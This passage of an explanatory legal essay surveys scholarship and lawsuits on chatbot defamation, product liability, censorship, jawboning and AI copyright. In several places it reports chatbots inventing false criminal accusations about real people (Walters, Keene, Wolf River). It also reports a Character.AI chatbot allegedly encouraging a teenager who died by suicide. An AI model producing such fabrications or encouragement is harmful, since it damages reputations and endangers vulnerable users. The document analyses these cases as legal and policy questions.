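Volokh, who also rejects immunity for invented libels, proposes a "notice-and-blocking" rule. Once Roe tells the company that a statement is false, the company must take reasonable steps to stop its program from repeating it. The company can't easily delete one claim from a trained model, but it can filter the model's output before a user sees it. If the responsible employees know about the falsehood and do nothing, Roe has evidence of negligence, and a public figure would have evidence of actual malice. Volokh also thinks people could bring negligent design claims, for example if a company doesn't check whether its program's quotations are real.

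This is close to the notice-based liability that *Zeran* rejected for platforms, and it has some of the same drawbacks. A politician could complain about a true but embarrassing answer, and the company might block it to avoid a dispute. A narrow filter will also miss paraphrases, while a filter on Roe's name would hide her from customers who need a plumber. But unlike deleting a user's post, blocking a chatbot's answer does not silence a person who wrote it.

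Nina Brown, another contributor to the 2023 symposium in which *Authorbots* appeared, starts from the same problem as Bambauer and Surdeanu. She thinks developers will almost never have the state of mind that defamation law requires, so she turns to products liability. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Brown would call a model defective if its design made defamatory statements likely. Brown's examples include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational material over accurate material, and failing to test the system or take steps against hallucination.

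Kaminski wonders whether the Supreme Court would accept this way around actual malice. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind so that fear of punishment would not deter lawful speech. Kaminski thinks the opinion leaves room for Brown's approach. An older obstacle is *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Court did not let a public figure avoid the actual malice requirement by suing for emotional distress instead. Brown's theory therefore looks safer for private plaintiffs like Roe, who need it less because they generally have to prove only negligence.

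Jane Bambauer, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Florida, asks whether an AI company owes anyone a duty of care. Without a duty, even a very careless company is not negligent. Her article concerns physical injury, as when a chatbot calls a poisonous mushroom edible. The Ninth Circuit once held that the publisher of a mushroom guidebook had no duty to check its accuracy. Courts might treat chatbots the same way, or they might compare a specialized medical chatbot to a doctor, who owes patients a much greater duty. Jane Bambauer also considers comparing developers to the parents of "wandering precocious children." Courts would then look at how well developers supervise their programs and correct recurring harms.

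She would have courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media, according to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of her article from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. That presumption would protect developers from most negligence claims over injuries, but it is less persuasive when the program invents the dangerous advice. The publisher in the mushroom case had printed someone else's book, and a chatbot company may be more like the author.

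### What the defamation suits show about fault

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the clearest American test so far. When journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, it invented an accusation that radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl had seen ChatGPT hallucinate before and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and the court held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact.

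The court partly agreed with Bambauer and Surdeanu on negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a program it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make any developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took." But the court looked at what OpenAI had done, and did not say that a program's lack of a mind rules out fault. An expert for OpenAI testified that its efforts to prevent errors were "industry-leading," and Walters offered no evidence to rebut that or to show what a reasonable publisher would have done. A plaintiff with such evidence might do better. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard it has to meet, while smaller companies may fall short of it.

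Notice matters more in Robert Starbuck's suit against Google. He says that he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that his letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in the suit date from August 14 or later. Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he must eventually prove that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Courts call this bringing actual malice "home" to them. Judge Adams did not have the letters but let the case continue because they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have acted and did not. Volokh and Bambauer discuss how unusually permissive Delaware's rules are at this stage.

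Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relies on the output of Google's AI tools to claim that they showed falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately biased them against people like him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory of actual malice, which the judge called "sensational." Nothing suggests that a chatbot's statements about its maker's motives are reliable, and Starbuck's main complaint is that these tools make things up. Google says that he misused the tools to get the statements, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025), which again raises the problem of leading questions, this time with the plaintiff as the user.

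Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias. The settlement produced no ruling on fault. The article also reported that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

*Keene v. Google* shows how notice might work in practice and where it might fall short. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained, and he says that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error." A federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended complaint adds several later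 statements. One, from June 2026, again says that he is serving a life sentence. If Keene can prove that, he has the kind of repeated falsehood that Volokh's rule is meant to cover. Another, from September, calls him a former "drug-dealing kingpin." A filter for the life-sentence claim would not have caught that statement, and it is harder to argue that his earlier complaints warned Google about it.

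Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the strongest claim. It says that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that the pages they cited did not mention any such suit. Former customers told the company they had cancelled after searching Google, according to PPC Land, and one lost contract was worth $150,000. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains why the case is stronger than most. The company does not appear to be a public figure, so it would not need to prove actual malice, and it has evidence of financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge, without ruling on fault, sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it.

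The courts also disagree about disclaimers. Bambauer and Surdeanu advised developers to keep telling users that their software is not designed for accuracy, and in *Walters* such warnings helped OpenAI win. The judges in *Starbuck* and *Keene* would not rely on such warnings before hearing evidence about what users saw. Volokh argues, in a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. That seems right for Wolf River, because its customers could be worried enough to choose another installer without being certain that the attorney general had sued the company.

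A court in Munich went further in 2026, when it rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, but Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google's search had returned a similar answer even after the claimants sent a formal warning, according to PPC Land. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order, so it did not matter that the AI has no mind. But such an order does not compensate claimants for customers they have already lost.

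### When the harm is physical

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether products liability applies to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, that allegedly encouraged him. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia argued for strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

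In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she let Garcia treat the app as a product. This was a setback for the presumption Jane Bambauer favours. But the judge limited the product claims to defects in the app's design, such as how it dealt with children, and excluded claims based on the ideas it expressed. Brown would need a court to go further, because Roe's complaint is about the words themselves.

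No higher court will review that ruling in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case along with several similar suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Families have since brought more suits. Claims that a chatbot's design was at fault have so far gone further in injury suits than in defamation suits, perhaps because a company can add an age check without deciding which statements are true.

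### Bambauer's case for regulating software

When Bambauer and Surdeanu compare errors to the tides, they cite "Ghost in the Network," a law review article that Bambauer published in 2014. It starts from the same premise, that failures in complex software are inevitable, but calls for more regulation. Bambauer argued that because some cyberattacks will always succeed, the law should concentrate on limiting the damage. He wanted the government to use funding and legal mandates to make firms spread their data over many locations and run varied hardware and software, so that one break-in would expose less. He also wanted the government to have better access to the market where hackers sell flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

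In "Cybersecurity for Idiots" (2021), Bambauer proposed punishing the worst security practices. He borrowed from negligence per se, a doctrine under which someone who breaks a safety law counts as careless, without argument about what a reasonable person would have done. Regulators would set a minimum level of security, based on existing standards, and penalize firms that fell below it. A firm that left every customer's device on the same default password could not defend itself by having experts argue that its care was reasonable. Firms would know in advance what to avoid, and regulators with small budgets could concentrate on easy cases.

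Bambauer developed this idea with Melanie Teplinsky, a cybersecurity lawyer, after the White House proposed in 2023 to make software companies more responsible for insecure products. In "Shields Up for Software," which Lawfare published that December, they recommended a safe harbor from liability for companies that followed listed best practices and an "inverse safe harbor," meaning automatic liability, for companies that engaged in listed worst practices. Other companies would face whatever standard of care the new law set. Their Lawfare primer of May 2024 examined how standards of care and safe harbors could work together. Under negligence, a safe harbor mainly saves a careful company from having to prove its care in court. It is worth much more under strict liability, because careful companies would otherwise be liable too.

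Bambauer designed these rules for insecure software, so applying them to a chatbot's false statements is an inference. They would fit in some respects. Limiting the damage from unavoidable errors could mean correcting them quickly, much as Volokh proposes. A list of worst practices might include ignoring repeated complaints about the same falsehood, or citing pages without checking that they support an accusation. Such a list would have given Walters the standard of care he failed to supply. But security regulators can tell a firm to change a default password without judging anyone's speech, whereas rules about what a chatbot may say would raise First Amendment objections, which Bambauer takes seriously.

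The proposals are consistent with the conclusion of *Authorbots*, because Bambauer can oppose liability for errors that nobody could prevent and still support it for indefensible practices. Insecure software can also do far more damage than he expected from chatbot libel in 2023. His reasons for the two positions are harder to reconcile. An insecure program has no mind either, yet he is willing to judge its maker by the maker's conduct. The two lists of practices would also be pointless unless the threat of liability changed how companies behave, even though liability will not remove every bug.

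A safe harbor would also leave some victims without compensation. If a chatbot company followed every listed practice and its program still produced the false claim that Roe had been convicted, she would bear the loss herself. It would therefore matter a great deal who wrote the list. In *Walters*, the only expert evidence about what a careful developer does came from OpenAI.

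## How far should government pressure and copyright restrict speech and AI?

Bambauer wrote about censorship for more than a decade before he wrote about chatbots. Nearly every government blocks something on the internet, and he wanted a way to tell acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones. His recent work on copyright concerns another kind of restriction, the control that authors and artists have, or want, over AI.

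### Judging censorship by its process

Bambauer (2009), in *Cybersieves*, started from the fact that countries disagree about what to block. Saudi Arabia filtered pornography, the United Arab Emirates blocked every site under Israel's national domain, and American search engines removed links to copyrighted songs. People who judge these policies by their content tend to approve of the countries that share their values. Bambauer proposed looking at how a government decides what to block, and asked four questions:

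- Openness: does the government admit that it filters the internet, and explain why?
- Transparency: does it say what material it blocks and by what criteria?
- Narrowness: does the filter catch that material and leave everything else alone?
- Accountability: can citizens take part in the decisions?

Saudi Arabia was much more open than China about its filtering. A Saudi user who tried to reach a banned site saw a page explaining that the block was deliberate, and the authorities published their reasons, citing both the Koran and a US government commission on pornography. A Chinese user saw only a broken connection, which might have been a technical fault, and officials rarely admitted to filtering.

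Bambauer took the idea partly from research on health care. A dying patient may want her health plan to pay for an unproven treatment, while the plan has to save money for its other members. She is more likely to accept a refusal if the plan publishes its criteria and lets her appeal.

Bambauer acknowledged that a good process does not make a policy right. Saudi Arabia could block websites about minority religions in a way that was open, precise and popular, and an outsider could still object. His questions are more useful for exposing bad faith. Uzbekistan, for example, redirected users from banned sites to harmless ones, which suggests that it did not want to defend its choices.

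### Five ways to censor

Three years later, Bambauer applied these questions to the United States. In February 2011, federal officials seized the domain mooo.com while pursuing ten sites accused of distributing child pornography. About 84,000 other sites shared the domain. Visitors to one man's blog about his family and hobbies instead found a government notice about child pornography. The government reversed the seizure three days later.

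In *Orwell's Armchair*, Bambauer (2012) uses "censorship" as a neutral term for any government action that stops a willing speaker from reaching a willing listener in advance, rather than punishing the speaker afterwards. He describes five methods of censorship.

| Method | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Filters a network that it runs | A Virginia county blocked pornography on its free public Wi-Fi |
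| Deputizing intermediaries | Requires private companies by law to block material | The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a failed bill against foreign piracy sites |
| Pretext | Uses a law written for another purpose | Kentucky seized 141 domain names connected with gambling |
| Payment | Makes funding conditional on filtering | Libraries had to install filters to receive certain federal subsidies |
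| Persuasion | Presses companies to act on their own | Officials urged companies to drop WikiLeaks |

Bambauer calls direct control and deputizing "hard" censorship, because the government openly imposes its choice. Pretext, payment and persuasion are "soft."

The campaign against WikiLeaks shows why soft methods worried Bambauer. In 2010, after the site published secret American diplomatic cables, Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon, which hosted it. Amazon dropped the site within 24 hours. PayPal stopped processing donations, citing a State Department letter, and Mastercard and Visa followed. Bambauer doubted that a court would have ordered any of this. Because the companies had formally made their own decisions, WikiLeaks had little basis for a constitutional challenge. The pressure was also selective, since officials made no such attempt to stop the *New York Times* from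 publishing the same cables.

American courts had struck down federal laws that restricted online material directly, but they placed few limits on soft methods. The government therefore had the most freedom to use the methods that Bambauer considered least legitimate. He concluded that if the United States was going to censor the internet, Congress should pass a statute authorising it. Under his proposal, only the attorney general could ask for a blocking order. The site's owner would get notice and at least 90 days to respond, the material would stay up until a court had ruled, and each order would expire within a year. Bambauer was sceptical that the country should block anything, but he called SOPA a step in the right direction because its sponsors had at least been open about what they wanted to block.

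David Post, in *Orwell's Metaphors*, replied that advice on how to censor better can look like encouragement, and asked readers to imagine similar advice about torture. He also pointed out that Bambauer had signed a letter opposing SOPA's counterpart in the Senate. Post accepted that SOPA's defeat supported Bambauer's argument, since people could read the bill and tell Congress they disliked it. His main objection was that a fair hearing takes time and money. He argued that, with billions of people online, the courts could not handle the requests if even a small fraction of the affected site owners asked for a hearing.

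Bambauer's statute partly avoids this problem by letting only the attorney general request orders. But if the attorney general brings few cases, most of the unlawful material will stay online, and officials will still be tempted to press informally for its removal.

James Grimmelmann's *The Illegal Process* (2013), a reply written almost entirely as questions, raised that possibility. He asked whether officials who found the statute's safeguards inconvenient would go back to soft methods, and whether a lawful route would increase the total amount of censorship: "Does legitimate censorship legitimate censorship?" He also doubted that anyone could decide by procedure alone, without considering a book's contents, whether someone should be allowed to read it.

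*Cybersieves* had largely conceded the point about content. The worry about adding to censorship is harder to answer, because the safeguards Bambauer lists would bind an official who seeks a court order but not a senator's aide who calls Amazon.

### When officials lean on companies

In *Against Jawboning* (2015), Bambauer defines jawboning as informal enforcement, such as a threat, by officials acting at or beyond the edge of their legal authority. Online platforms are easy targets because they have little reason to fight for any single post and politicians can threaten to take away their Section 230 immunity. Bambauer proposes legal limits on jawboning, more transparency, damage to the reputations of officials who engage in it, and a general effort to label it illegitimate. The law professor Tim Wu, by contrast, has defended agencies that use threats in place of formal rules.

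The Supreme Court decided two jawboning cases in 2024. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun rights group sued Maria Vullo, who had headed New York's financial regulator. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she allegedly told an insurer that she would overlook violations of insurance law if it stopped covering gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment.

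*Murthy v. Missouri* concerned the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they could not link the government's pressure to the removal of their own posts. The platforms had started removing such material before Biden took office.

In the Knight Institute's *Be Careful What You Ask For* (2023), written just after the Court agreed to hear *Murthy*, Bambauer hoped the Court would say where persuasion ends and coercion begins. It did not do so, at least explicitly. But in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024), he found more guidance in the opinions than other commentators had. He thought *Vullo* showed what a good claim looks like and *Murthy* showed what a weak one lacks. Genevieve Lakier (2026) goes further and reads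 *Vullo* as setting a rule, but thinks it will matter only if courts and other institutions give it effect. A July 2025 appeals court ruling in the case supports her caution. The court held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Bambauer proposed a more explicit test. A court would first ask whether a reasonable person would have understood a government official to be making a threat. If not, the official was free to speak, as when a surgeon general complains about false health claims. If so, the court would weigh the official's authorization against their power, meaning how much harm they could do and how likely that harm was. Courts should be most suspicious when an official has little authorization and a lot of power.

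Bambauer is inconsistent about what the official needs authorization to do. In one place he says it is to regulate the speech, and in another, to carry out the threatened action. The difference matters in *Vullo*. The case is easy under the first version because Vullo had no authority over anyone's views on guns, but it is hard under the second because she did have authority to punish insurers for breaking insurance law.

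Bambauer admits that his test gives no clear answer when an official has both real authority and power. His example was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, publicly suggested that broadcasters could face regulatory action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week. Jotwell's review of Lakier's article includes the pressure on ABC and its owner, Disney, among its examples. The FCC has power over station owners who need licences renewed or mergers approved. By law, it must regulate broadcasting in the public interest but may not censor. A court using Bambauer's test would have to decide which of these provisions mattered more, without guidance from the test.

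It works better for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose authority over unfair business practices Congress defined narrowly. The agency demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and a trial court blocked the demand as retaliation. The Cato Institute's *Media Matters for America v. FTC* describes the institute's brief, which urged the appeals court to adopt the framework from Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Murthy*. Under that framework, courts consider the official's authority, what the official said and how the company reacted. Bambauer had predicted that the dissent would be unusually influential, but he would leave out the company's reaction, because some companies give in to mild criticism and others resist real threats.

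Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced a bill against jawboning in 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Government by Raised Eyebrow*. Calvert notes in *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) that officials can put the same pressure on companies whose AI systems generate speech. A developer may give in more readily than a social media platform, since no user will complain about a deleted post.

### Is training a model fair use?

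Developers copy enormous numbers of copyrighted works to train their models. Whether they need permission depends mainly on whether the copying is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

In June 2025, Bambauer and his Florida colleague Thinh Nguyen argued in The Hill that training AI on copyrighted works qualifies as fair use (*The US Copyright Office is wrong about artificial intelligence*). They compare a model to a person who learns language and ideas by reading. They also compare training to Google's copying of web pages for its search index, which courts have allowed. Because a model needs millions or billions of works, they say, only the largest companies could afford the licences,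 and the United States might fall behind China. Authors could still sue over output that reproduced their work.

In *Generative AI Training*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that some training on copyrighted material will be fair use and some will not. It placed non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works at one end, and copying from pirate sites to produce competing material at the other, with many uses in between. Bambauer and Nguyen are therefore wrong that the Office concluded such training is not fair use. They also object that the Office looked at how developers build AI systems instead of how people use them, but it treated a model's eventual use as part of the question. They had better grounds for criticizing the Office's view that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with similar works, even if it copies none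 of theirs.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use, and accepted a comparison with teaching children to write. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but refused to excuse the company for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, in a deal that received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Bambauer and Nguyen do not discuss piracy, though their comparison with human readers assumes "an authorized copy."

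Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* for a much narrower reason, which was that Judge Vince Chhabria found the authors suing it had not produced good enough evidence of harm to their market. He warned that training without permission would often be illegal and rejected the comparison with teaching children, because a model can turn out endless competing works. Letting authors sue over replicas, as Bambauer and Nguyen suggest, would not help a novelist who loses sales to thousands of machine-written novels that copy none of her sentences.

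The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS Intelligence in September 2026 is a more direct setback. ROSS had used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The tool answered questions with relevant court opinions and did not show users the summaries. The Rio Times reported that the court held the copying was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI. Bambauer and Nguyen had argued that AI-driven search deserves the same protection as Google. *ROSS* suggests that the comparison fails when the developer competes directly with the company whose material it copied. That could also matter for chatbots, because readers who get a good summary of many websites, a feature of AI search that Bambauer and Nguyen praise, may never visit the sites.

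Their description of AI also differs from the one in *Authorbots*, where Bambauer and Surdeanu wrote that people reason and chatbots regurgitate. The change suits the legal argument, because a company seeking immunity for a false statement benefits if the model only repeated someone else's words, while a company facing a copyright claim benefits if the model learned from them and wrote something new. The two positions can be consistent, since one answer may repeat a source while another does not. But a company that proves close copying to win a defamation case would give the source's author evidence of infringement, and Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims.

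### Artists and their imitators

In April 2023, an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that used AI voice filters to imitate Drake and The Weeknd. People played it more than 11 million times before the singers' record label had it taken down. Members of Congress responded to such imitations with bills including the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance.

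In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, an essay published in the Georgetown Law Journal's online edition in January 2026, Bambauer and Woods (2024) expect these bills to fail. They see the bills as an attempt to create moral rights, which let authors insist on credit, refuse false credit and object to alterations of their work. Congress and the courts have resisted such rights for decades.

The United States joined the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that requires moral rights, in 1989. Congress later passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which covers only works of fine art and is usually thought to fall short of the treaty's requirements. In 1988, Congress had required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films, but it repealed the rule four years later. In 2005, it protected companies whose software skips offensive scenes in films watched at home, despite directors'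 objections.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). A company had edited an old Fox television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own. Fox sued under trademark law. The Court ruled against it, partly because a right to credit would have let Fox keep some control over the series forever.

Bambauer and Woods find the same hostility in the rules on who counts as an author. US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create at work, and a similar rule applies to some commissioned works, including contributions to films. The person who made the work has no moral rights in it. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a consultant who wrote some of the dialogue for *Malcolm X* claimed to be a co-author. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim because he had not controlled the film, and it worried about similar claims from editors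 and former spouses. Bambauer and Woods point out that the court treated the director, Spike Lee, as the film's guiding mind, but he was not its legal author either, because he had made it for Warner Brothers as a work for hire. Britain and France avoid this problem by letting a studio own the copyright while the creators keep their moral rights.

British law also treats whoever made the arrangements for creating a computer-generated work as its author. Bambauer and Woods do not say who, if anyone, should own AI output in the United States, and neither does the article with Nguyen. Under current US law, copyright protects only what a human created, so nobody owns the copyright in material an AI system produced entirely by itself.

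The prediction was right about the first NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and which lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsors introduced a new version in April 2025. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will also lapse.

But the NO FAKES Act may have better prospects than the history of moral rights suggests. It protects a person's voice and face, not an author's relationship with a work, and 38 states already recognize some version of that right. It also has the support of the record labels' trade association, a powerful group that Bambauer and Woods say got Congress to expand the work-for-hire rules in 1999 in a way that hurt musicians, until protests forced a reversal. Congress has also already acted against some AI imitations. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including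 AI-generated ones. That law is about abuse, not artistic control, which fits Bambauer and Woods' view that how supporters present a bill matters.

They advise artists to stop appealing to natural rights and make economic arguments instead, for example by showing that credit encourages people to create. They also recommend trademark law, which forbids sellers from misleading buyers about who made or endorsed a product. *Dastar* is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Fox complained about missing credit, while Drake would complain that listeners took someone else's song for his. But trademark law depends on buyers being confused. If the songwriter had clearly labelled the track as an AI imitation, Drake would have had a much weaker claim, even though the song would have used his voice just as much.
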